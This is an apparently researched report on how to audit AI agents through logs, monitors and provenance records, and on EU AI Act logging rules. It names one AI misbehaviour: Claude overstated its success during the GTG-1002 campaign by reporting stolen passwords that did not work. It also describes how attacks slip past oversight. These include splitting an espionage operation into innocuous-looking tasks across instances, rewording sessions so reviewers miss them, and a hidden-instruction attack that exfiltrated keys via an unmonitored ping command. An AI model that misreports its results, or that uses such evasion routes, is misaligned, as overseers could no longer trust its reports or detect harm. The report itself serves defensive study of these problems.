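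Another option is to have a second model review labelled messages. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), software finds every protected record that could have influenced a message, and a model then compares those records with the text. This review should let many harmless messages through, but it makes the barrier depend on the model's judgement.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check after the fact. Its auditor, NeuroTaint, first looks for copied or reworded content. If it finds none, it has a model predict whether the agent would have taken the same action without the suspect source. This approximates the paired runs of noninterference, with a prediction replacing the second run. On the paper's own 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint's F1 was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, which mainly checks whether a path exists from source to destination. Half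 the scenarios were positive, so flagging every one would have scored 0.67.

Summaries cause a different problem because they can remove the words an overseer would search for. Wu and Gong show how "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" can become "Improved login security" after two rewrites, and a search for "Titan" would miss the final version. A token attached to the source would survive if software carried it through every step.

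In one of their tests, however, a small model assigned the data types by reading the agents' replies, which is the text that a summary changes. It identified exactly the right set of types in only 24% of cases. It still let through fewer violations than the larger models they tried, partly because it tended to list too many types.

Planting a recognisable phrase in the source doesn't reliably solve this. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) inserted random strings and absurd claims into one model role's private reasoning. A later role never repeated them, whether or not it had access to that reasoning. Changing the private text and measuring the effect on the later role did distinguish the two conditions, with influence scores of 54.4% with access and 13.6% without.

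Restrictions can also get lost as agents pass data along. In an example from *MasDrift* (2026), a user asks for an audit of customer-support tickets and wants to review the findings before anyone outside sees them. The chief agent passes this restriction to a supervisor agent, which leaves it out when it delegates to two workers. Both workers then send the record on. A provenance link would show where the findings came from, but an overseer would also need the user's original restriction to recognise the violation.

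Finally, information can travel by routes that nobody records. Janssen's examples include a person copying text from one screen to another, tools whose inner workings are hidden, and the timing of messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which hidden instructions made Claude Code read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`. Even a log that linked the keys to the command would not have exposed the leak if nobody had classified `ping` as an outside channel.

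The same work gives an example from the Hugging Face incident. Agents in separate, supposedly isolated runs communicated through a shared software package download service that also let them store data. If the company had not logged what agents wrote there, its records would have shown no link between the runs, and an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the isolation had worked.

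## Attacks divided among many sessions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers' software divided each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and only the attackers' software kept track of how the tasks fitted together.

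Once Anthropic grouped the activity, it could see that the peak involved thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The amount of data going into the model also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. An overseer can measure both patterns from timestamps and message sizes if an identifier links the requests. Neither proves an attack, because many honest companies also send Claude several requests a second. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but does not specify which signals did so.

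Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them, so the investigation produced the list of accounts rather than starting from it. The company could see only what the attackers did with Claude. It also found that Claude often overstated its success, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. A log of the model's text would therefore include claims of some break-ins that never happened, and the targets' systems would be better evidence of what happened.

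### Three ways to read the same sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests how much it helps to read sessions together. It uses CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of two sets of 54 invented scenarios. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each set has about 1,100 sessions, but only 109 messages belong to an attack, about four per attack scenario.

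Each scenario comes with one of seven short policies that determine what counts as a violation by the agent. For example, the customer-support agent may answer questions about orders but may not run code, and the agent that manages deployments may not touch live systems without approval. Without a policy, a reviewer could not tell whether reading a settings file was part of an attack or routine maintenance.

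Azarafrooz had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the scenarios in three ways:

- One session at a time. The scenario counts as an attack if any session breaks the policy by itself.
- The full log, with all of a scenario's sessions in chronological order in one prompt.
- A buffer, in which software selects up to 50 messages and the model reads only those.

In the first set, the session-by-session reader could catch every attack, so that set mainly tests whether the extra material makes attacks harder to detect. For the second set, another model reworded the sessions that this reader had flagged, keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. The harmless scenarios are identical in both sets, so each reader's false alarms are the same for both.

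| Reader | Attacks caught, first set (of 26) | Attacks caught, second set (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The session-by-session reader had a perfect score on the first set, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. When one flagged session is enough to flag a whole scenario, small error rates per session become large ones per scenario. The harmless scenarios have about 17 sessions each, so a false alarm rate of 1.4% per session would flag 21% of them, which is the rate for ordinary work.

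In the second set, the full-log reader missed six attacks that the session-by-session reader caught, even though the longest log took up only about 15% of what the model can read at once. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages carry less weight among dozens of sessions that look authorised.

### What the selection contributed

The buffer's lead over the full log is less about linking sessions than the totals suggest. The scenarios that Azarafrooz lists by name allow a breakdown of the second set:

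| Attacks in the second set | One session at a time | Full log | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still visible in a single session (14) | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Hidden from session-by-session review (12) | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Only the second row contains cross-boundary violations, and there the buffer caught one more than the full log. Most of the buffer's lead comes from the first row, where selection kept the model from overlooking evidence contained in a single session. Reading across sessions was still necessary. Together, the full log and the buffer caught seven of the 12 hidden attacks, and none of the three readers caught the other five.

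The software that fills the buffer represents each message's meaning as numbers, as Clio does. It compares the message with examples of requests that comply with the agent's policy, and admits the message if it is further from the norm than 90% of those examples. Admitted messages keep their original wording, unlike in hierarchical summarization. If the buffer overflows, the software merges the most similar entries.

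However, each attack scenario has only 22 to 40 messages, too few to fill the 50 slots, so the admission threshold alone determined which messages were kept. The experiment therefore does not test the harder decision of what to discard when the slots are full, which a company with millions of messages would have to make.

The buffer reader also had its own instructions, and Azarafrooz leaves open how much of the improvement came from them. The reader received messages ranked by how unusual they were rather than chronologically. That ranking would be poorly suited to checking a rule about the order of events, such as one requiring approval before sending.

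Azarafrooz advises reading all the results as directional, which seems right for 26 attacks. In the second set, the buffer alone caught seven attacks and the full log alone caught one. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The scenarios are synthetic, the instructions were first drafts, and the readers and the model that reworded the sessions are all Claude models. Other companies' models might not fail on the same scenarios. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, a security company, and released the scenarios but not the code.

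Azarafrooz writes that the rewording hid 14 of the 26 attacks from session-by-session review and left 12 visible, but the results table lists 14 as visible and 12 as hidden. The list of hidden scenarios has 12 names, which supports the table, so the breakdown above uses the table's figures.

The full log has a higher overall benchmark score than the buffer on both sets. However, 30% of that score depends on how stable the buffer's contents are, because a stable buffer is cheaper to process, and readers with no buffer automatically get full marks for this part. The counts of attacks and false alarms are a fairer comparison.

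### Keys that link sessions

CSTM-Bench hands each reader a bundle of sessions that belong to one scenario. An overseer of a real service first has to find them among perhaps a million others, and for that the records need a join key. Four candidates come up repeatedly, and each of them can fail:

| Key | Sessions it brings together | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything one customer asked for | One operator uses many accounts, or many people share one |
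| Target | Steps aimed at one organisation or computer | The target's own staff work on it too, and it may have several names |
| File | Sessions that read or passed on one document | A summary or an edited copy has a different hash |
| Destination | Sessions that sent data to one address | Thousands of customers use the same storage service |

Grouping by account exposed the campaign spread over twenty agents only because the attacker reused each account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They made over 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. AI News notes that such requests often look harmless individually, but that the pattern becomes clear when near-identical ones arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

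Banning a group of accounts does not stop its traffic for long either. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An overseer who treated these shared accounts as one customer would have combined the activity of three organisations.

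Two other cases from Anthropic show that an account may not identify who is using the model. One account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the other case, attackers spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, which is a password that lets software call the model. Their requests were logged under the victim's account, so grouping by account would have mixed the attackers' work with the victim's.

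Account histories are useful only if attackers reuse identities. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) scores product-review accounts by how often they reappear where ratings look distorted. It states that this method may find nothing if an attacker uses each identity only once.

Companies can use other fields instead. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic attributed campaigns to the three laboratories using IP address matches, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies. For a campaign like GTG-1002, the target might link sessions better than the account, since it would connect the steps against one organisation even if they came from different accounts. But the target usually appears only in a tool call's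 arguments, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

Rare shared values are also much better evidence that sessions are related than common ones. If *n* sessions share a value, it links *n(n − 1)/2* pairs of sessions. A private server that appears in five sessions links ten pairs, which a person could review in an afternoon. A popular storage service that appears in 10,000 sessions links about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them meaningless. Overseers can ignore very common values or require two keys to match, such as the file and the destination.

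A monitor can also group sessions with no shared key at all. The one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* works in four steps:

1. A language model scores each new request for suspiciousness.
2. Software places the request in a cluster with similar requests from any account.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. When enough suspicion has built up, a language model reads those entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

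The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The team hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which reads each conversation separately, caught 75% at a similar error rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, at an error rate of about 1.5%.

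That ratio is still more favorable than a real service's. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, refusing 1.5% by mistake would affect about 400 customers. Similarity is better suited to choosing what a reviewer should read than to deciding that someone broke a rule, because unconnected customers can make similar requests. Related sessions can also end up in different clusters, a problem the team reduced by comparing each request with several nearby clusters.

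As with roll-ups, a company should keep the full log after selecting messages for review, because a message left out today may matter when a related session arrives next month. Recording which messages a reviewer received, and which version of the selection rule chose them, would also let an auditor work out why the reviewer missed an attack.

### Whether requests reveal more than logs

Azarafrooz argues that overseers should watch the requests that reach an agent, because a log of what followed can only contain less information about an attacker's goal. The argument assumes that influence runs along a single chain:

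```
attacker's goal → request → agent's actions → log
```

Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the log depends on the goal only through the earlier links, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives:

```
I(goal; request) ≥ I(goal; actions) ≥ I(goal; log)
```

The theorem is correct, but the chain it assumes often doesn't hold. The coding agent in *Clawed and Dangerous* sent out passwords because a report it was summarising contained hidden instructions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker has planted such instructions, and that the agent always follows them. The user's request is the same either way, so it carries zero bits of information about whether there is an attack. The log of tool calls shows whether the agent sent the passwords out, so it carries one bit. The inequality fails because the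 attacker's intent reached the agent through the report rather than the user's request.

Azarafrooz could reply that the document is also an input and belongs in the chain. The inequality would then hold in this case, but the overseer would need a log of everything the agent read, which is much larger than a list of requests.

A log can also store the requests themselves, which OpenTelemetry supports as an option. Such a log contains at least as much information about the goal as the requests do, plus whatever it records about actions. The argument is therefore a good reason to record requests, but not to prefer them to logs.

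The experiment gives another reason for caution, because the model did better with the buffer than with the full log. Software computes the buffer from the full log, so by the same theorem the buffer cannot contain more information about an attack than the log does. But mutual information measures what a perfect reader could extract, and the readers in this test were far from perfect.

Azarafrooz makes a stronger practical argument that watching requests could stop an attack before it does damage, while a log query may run hours later. CSTM-Bench does not test whether the buffer can catch attacks early, because the model gave one verdict on each complete scenario. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports that its monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary one. Overseers would still need later records to learn what an agent actually did, because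 requests don't show it.

### A day as a boundary

Overseers who read sessions together still have to decide how far back to look. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates intrusions using records of which programs used which files and network connections. A detection model raises alerts, and a team of AI agents checks them and reconstructs the attack. The system treats all of one day's alerts as one campaign. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, it can merge two unrelated attacks from the same day into one false account, and it splits an attack that lasts several days.

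Their results include a likely example of the second problem. In data from a US defence research exercise, they list an attack called "Nginx Backdoor" on 6, 12 and 13 April 2018, and the system investigated each date separately. The stages listed for 6 April include the initial break-in, but those for 12 April include only later stages, such as movement to other machines. If the three dates belong to one campaign, someone who read only the 12 April account would learn how the attackers spread but not how they first got in.

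An investigation cost between 6 cents and about three dollars per day of logs, depending on the model and the data, so cost is not an obvious obstacle to longer windows. But longer windows do make the first problem worse, because they show the agents more unrelated alerts.

Fixed windows can separate events that are close together. If each window runs from midnight to midnight, two related events six hours apart, occurring at a random time of day, fall in different windows a quarter of the time. Overlapping windows avoid this. If each window lasts *W* hours and a new one starts every *S* hours, any two events up to *W − S* hours apart share at least one window. For example, 48-hour windows that start every midnight cover all pairs of events up to 24 hours apart, but the system processes each event twice.

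The rule about same-day orders applies to one calendar day, so grouping sessions by day fits it exactly, provided every department uses the same time zone. A ban on sending confidential files outside the company covers no fixed period, and months may pass between the session that copies a file and the session that sends it. For rules like this, a company could keep a small permanent table of which sessions handled each confidential file, including any copies the agents made. Software could then check every outgoing file against the table without rereading months of logs.

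## Counting the actions that no log recorded

An overseer who checks outgoing files against a table of past sessions will miss any session whose actions never reached the log. Companies often answer doubts about a log by signing its entries and linking them in a hash chain. These measures protect the entries from alteration (integrity) but do not establish that every action has an entry (completeness).

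### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

In a hash chain, editing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. A writer who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider has kept a copy of the latest hash.

| What happened | Detectable from the chain alone | Detectable with an outside copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an old entry and left the rest | Yes | Yes |
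| The writer rebuilt the whole chain | No | Yes |
| Someone removed the newest entries | No | Yes, if the copy covers them |
| Nobody ever entered the action | No | No |

The last row shows how the agent's log in the email audit could pass every check while omitting the fourth email. Zhao and colleagues prove that even an outside copy cannot reveal such an omission, because an omitted action changes neither the log nor the copy. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which publishes its hashes on a blockchain, states that it does not aim for completeness.

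*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with one model, mostly because of how it handles rejected replies and for similar reasons. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so their absence matters mainly to an overseer who wants to know what the agent tried to do.

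Dai and colleagues noticed the gap only because their test environment kept its own log of the messages between the model and the agent's software. Comparing the two logs also exposed 64 of the 66 changes they had planted in a set of records, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A second log can show what is missing from the first. It cannot show actions missing from both, but overseers can estimate how many there are from the overlap between the two logs.

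### Estimating the total from two logs

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. Overseers can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many agent actions no log recorded.

Suppose log A holds 80 actions, log B holds 60, and 48 appear in both. Log A caught 48 of the 60 actions in log B, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all actions, there were 100:

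```
estimated total:       80 × 60 / 48 = 100
recorded somewhere:    80 + 60 − 48 = 92
missing from both:     100 − 92     = 8
```

With numbers this small, a 95% interval for the total runs from about 92 to 108, so the logs could also be complete.

The estimate assumes that the logs miss actions independently, so that log A is equally likely to record an action whether or not log B did. But if both logs send their records through one server, and 20 more actions took place while it was down, the true total is 120. The logs would contain the same records as before, so the estimate would still be 100. The number of actions therefore fails the same-record test, and the estimate depends on the independence assumption as well as the logs.

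Even with a correct count, an auditor would not know what the eight missing actions were. The auditor could use the count to challenge a firm's claim that it logs everything, but not to decide whether all the agent's orders had approval. The method is meant for accidental losses, since a company that deliberately samples its traces already knows what share it dropped.

### The November 2026 test

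In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on a system that loses records on its own. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, and each action could leave evidence in three places: the program's own spans, the receiving side's access log, and the end state (the data and outgoing messages that existed when the run ended).

Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down the two relays that carried the spans and the access logs, and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions did not appear in the spans, the access logs or the end state. The estimate used the formula above, with the spans and access logs combined as one list and the end state as the other.

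The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. The estimate was typically off by about four actions, while a count of every action found in any record was off by 22. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too low to show that the method met its 90% target.

The exclusions look fairly harmless, because most occurred around times when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was low on battery. A bigger weakness is that the 277 runs reused the same 216 sessions, so they are not independent tests. Also, nobody deleted records on purpose, and an attacker who removed an action from all three places would leave nothing to estimate from.

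Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. One outage had hit both of the remaining logs, as in the example with 120 actions. A company gains very little by adding a second log on the same server as the first.

The end state also misses some actions, since later actions can overwrite or undo earlier ones. It showed 81% of the actions in the last fifth of a session but only 44% of those in the first fifth. This had little effect on the estimate here because sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some sessions near their beginning and others near their end. If all sessions had started together, an outage in the first seconds would have removed log records mainly of actions that the end state was also likely to miss, and the estimate would have been too low.

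### Six conditions for relying on the count

Theodoro draws six conditions from this test and four earlier studies, which simulated losses on complete logs:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, its last number is the total, and there is nothing to estimate.
2. Records of the same action share an exact identifier.
3. At least two logs itemise every route that an action can take, and neither loses a whole batch of records at once.
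4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval is wide enough to allow for losses in blocks.

An overseer has to check these assumptions against the system's design, because an estimate can look normal even when they are false. The earlier studies measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true number, and aimed for at least 0.90.

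Shared identifiers made the largest difference in a test where agents managed infrastructure. Coverage was 0.946 when records had exact identifiers and 0.401 when software matched them by what each action did. If two actions do the same thing, such as ordering the same chairs at the same price, the software may match records that belong to different actions. In the worked example, five false matches would raise the overlap from 48 to 53 and lower the estimate from 100 to about 91, which is fewer actions than the logs recorded.

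The 0.946 relied on identifiers from the test's own master list, which no auditor would have. Coverage in the same test was 0.859 with the call identifiers that an agent's software normally writes, because the end state did not include those identifiers. A company could probably narrow that gap by storing the call's identifier with each piece of data the agent changes.

Another study gave an agent a batch tool, which runs a script of many operations in one call. Theodoro expected the agent to use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions, but the agent used it for 86%. The logs recorded each script as one call, and coverage fell to 0.759. Adding one record for each action inside the script restored coverage to 0.949. Those records came from the master list, but a batch tool could write them itself.

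A script's records should also be sent separately. Coverage was 0.469 when a log lost all of a script's records together, and 0.952 when it lost the same records one by one. If the company's buying agent runs a script that places 40 orders, the script should leave 40 records, each with its own identifier, supplier and amount. Checking the rule about same-day orders requires the same detail.

### When a sequence counter does better

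A gateway can also number the actions that pass through it. If the surviving records run from 1 to 97 without 14 and 60, two are missing, plus any that came after 97. Theodoro compared this method with the estimate from three logs, using exact identifiers for both:

| Simulated loss | Coverage, three-log estimate | Coverage, sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost one at a time, at random | 0.952 | 0.944 |
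| A fifth more loss among actions that the end state cannot show | 0.254 | 0.952 |
| Blocks of 12 actions lost together | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| All three logs do badly in the same sessions | 0.194 | 0.480 |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 0.926 | 0.002 |

The counter is the better choice if every action passes through it and records disappear independently of one another. Its intervals were also about a third narrower in the first row. It fails badly when actions bypass it, because they never get a number and so leave no gap. The three-log estimate failed without warning in the second row, since its intervals were hardly wider than usual. Losses in blocks are easier to correct for. A wider interval, like the one in the live test, brought coverage back to 0.952 in a repeat of the third row's simulation.

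A company can both number actions at the gateway and compare logs. If the two methods give very different totals, it has a reason to look for a route that lets actions avoid being numbered.

### Refusing an action that cannot be recorded

A company can also try to prevent gaps by letting an action go ahead only after its record is stored. The service that Shaw tested does this by saving each decision about a tool call before answering. If the service cannot save the decision, the agent's software either refuses the call (failing closed) or runs it and saves a note that it ran without a decision (failing open).

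Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network cuts and a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. In a separate test of 17,810 calls, those set to fail closed never ran without recorded permission.

*Janus* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that move money. Before a step can run, the system also saves the answer of any person or program that checked it.

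### What the guarantee costs

Besides the delay on each call, the main drawback is the limit on each customer's log, a median of 58.5 decisions a second. The service has to add entries to a hash chain one at a time, and each addition occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds, so adding more agents to the same chain does not raise the limit. Separate chains increase the total, and four customers with their own chains together logged about three times as many decisions as one customer.

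Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Skipping that wait barely raised the limit and caused the lost decisions in Shaw's control experiment, so it is not worth doing. Distance to the database matters far more. With an extra 100 milliseconds on each round trip, the service delivered about one decision a second.

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), waiting for the disk takes roughly four milliseconds per record, close to Shaw's figure, although the results seem to conflict with Shaw's. A similar service handled about 27,000 requests a second without the wait and about 242 with it. The wait dominates because almost everything else in Beshane's system is fast.

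### Lost availability against lost evidence

Failing closed also means that a fault in the log stops the agents. When Shaw crashed the database for 20 seconds, about 90% of the fail-closed requests sent in that time got no decision. Service usually returned within a second or so of the repair.

Older systems face the same choice. Windows has a setting that halts the computer when it cannot write to its security log. Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for the setting, warns that it stops people from denying what they did but lets an attacker shut down a server by flooding its log. The setting is off by default. Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, can stop answering requests when its log's disk is full, and HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* advises customers to set up more than one log. The US standards agency NIST has an optional control for shutting down when logging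 fails. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that none of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it and that it does not apply if another log is available.

The right choice depends on the action. Making the buying agent wait an hour delays a few chairs, but one unrecorded order can prevent an auditor from ever confirming that all of that month's orders had approval. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are usually worth delaying for the same reason. An agent that alerts nurses to a patient's falling blood pressure should fail open, because a missed alert could do more harm than a missing record. Shaw's service lets customers choose a separate setting for each of an agent's roles, but it fails open by default.

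Failing open can still leave some evidence, because the note records that a call ran without a decision. But the agent's own software writes the note, and Shaw did not test whether the note would survive if that software crashed. Notes can also lead auditors to count one call as two. In one test, 65 calls had both a note and a decision, because the decision arrived after the software had stopped waiting. Shaw suggests linking the two records to prevent this.

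The choice comes up less often with a backup log, as long as the backup doesn't share a disk or network connection with the first log. Neither setting covers actions the agent takes without requesting permission, such as placing an order through a supplier's website.

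## What law and draft standards require, and what privacy removes

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for some AI systems, but it lets companies choose most of the fields. Data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, but names and addresses often link one department's records to another's.

### Who must keep logs, and from when

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article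 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor how it operates. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

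Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26, for some regulated products where product law gives equal protection. The invented agent that buys office chairs is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require a log.

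### What the articles leave open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The Act's articles on logging do not mention trace identifiers, approvals, provenance relations or event categories.

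They don't require a join key either. Suppose a hiring agent's provider keeps the model calls and the employer keeps the tool calls. Both could store their logs for six months, as the Act requires, and an auditor might still be unable to match them. The Act also requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and the suppliers of its models and tools, covering the information the provider needs to comply. The parties could fix the matching problem there by including a shared identifier. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the agreement requirement.

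Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, has a list of minimum log fields. The log must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally bars deployers from acting on such a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

The four minimum fields are not enough to check that rule, because they do not include when each officer confirmed the match or when police stopped the suspect. The fields can be identical whether two officers confirm a match before their colleagues stop the suspect or the second officer confirms it an hour after the stop.

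For high-risk systems in general, Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. An approval four seconds after a request might suggest that nobody read the request, but a longer delay doesn't show that the overseer read it.

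*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many failures arise when delegation or oversight breaks down. The text gives this reading some support, since a deployer can hardly monitor a system without knowing when staff overrode it. But Article 12 does not list such events, and no authority can enforce it before December 2027.

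### Standards still in draft

Two draft standards on AI system logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, could fill in the missing fields. Zhao and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026 and that prEN 18229-1 was under approval on 29 September. The European standard could matter more for the Act, because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Zhao and colleagues found that current guidance does not specify which records settle a claim, but they could not read either draft, and the drafts might specify this.

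The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues covers agents' permissions. It began as a personal proposal, according to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of the draft's writers. An IETF working group now has a version called AIMS. According to Zhao and colleagues, the seven minimum audit fields in version 00 of AIMS, from September 2026, omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient.

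A log with only those fields could therefore contain the same entry, `send_email`, whether the agent wrote to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper. AIMS requires tamper-evident records, but this would only protect an entry that doesn't show who received the email. Companies may log more than the minimum, and OWASP's guidance is to record the arguments too.

Another IETF draft proposes a signed record that commits to the exact request an authorization server approved, and a second record for the request the agent's software sent. An auditor could compare the two to detect whether the request changed after approval. But each commitment is a hash of the whole request, so an auditor can't read the recipient from it or search for every email to one address.

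### One email, field by field

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Checking whether a policy was followed can be such a purpose, so a company with a written list of its policies can more easily justify the fields it logs. Personal data must be deleted once it is no longer necessary, which is particularly difficult in hash-chained logs because deleting an old entry breaks the chain.

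Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a way to keep personal data out of such a log from the start. The system checks an agent's actions before they run, and a few companies use it in private pilots. It first computes a digest of all the action's details. Then it assigns each field to one of three tiers:

- Policy fields are useful for rules and don't identify anyone, so they leave the agent's software unchanged.
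- Derived fields are useful but identifying, so only a less specific version leaves.
- Payload fields have no legitimate use in a rule, so they contribute only to the digest.

For Oswal's example email, the result is:

| Field | Original value | Tier | What leaves the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `Jane.Doe@Customer.COM` | Derived | `customer.com` |
| Subject | "patient 778812 discharge summary" | Payload | Nothing |
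| Body size | 2,048 bytes | Policy | 2,048 bytes |
| Attachments | Two file hashes | Derived | The number 2 |

Classifying the whole email at once would not work. If the company treated emails as sensitive, it could not enforce a rule about outside recipients. If it treated them as harmless, the patient's number would end up in a permanent log.

The body's text is also payload in principle, but the request in this example contains only its size. The digest therefore doesn't cover the text, and two otherwise identical emails with different body text of the same size would leave the same record.

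### What an auditor can still verify

The log entry shows the type of action, the decision and the rule that matched. It also contains a second digest, computed from the tier rules that the agent's software applied. The checking service compares this digest with its own version, so it can detect an agent that is still using old rules.

If the auditor obtains the original email from another source, such as the mail gateway, they can recompute the first digest and confirm an exact match, including the subject line, but they need every field exactly as the agent's software hashed it. The software hashed the address with capitals, so a gateway that stores it in lower case would produce a different digest. The software could also compute the digest from details other than those it actually used. Oswal acknowledges this weakness and suggests a cryptographic proof, but has not built one.

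Some rules become impossible to write. The company can restrict emails to `customer.com`, but it can't allow Jane Doe and block a colleague at the same domain. It can't write a rule about subject lines either. The rule language in Oswal's system has no subject-line field, which makes this limit obvious and prevents an engineer from writing a subject-line rule that silently never matches.

The first version of the system removed identifiers from file paths but missed the number in `patient-record-778812` because it was part of a longer name. A test that searched the entire output for the number caught the error. The system now drops the last part of every path, including the file name, so a company can limit an agent to one folder but not to only the spreadsheets in that folder.

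This log also lacks information needed to check policy P-7 from the email audit, because a grant under P-7 names the exact recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor could still check P-7 using the gateway's and authorization server's logs, so minimising one log makes the others more important. If the gateway deletes its records after 30 days, a digest kept for years won't help unless someone else has kept the email.

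### A missing join key

Suppose a company forbids its agents to send one document to more than one outside recipient. On the same day, two agents in different departments each send an email with an attachment:

| Agent | Department | Recipient's domain | Attachments | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docs-1` | Legal | `customer.com` | 1 | `7be0…` |
| `docs-2` | Sales | `rival.example` | 1 | `c419…` |

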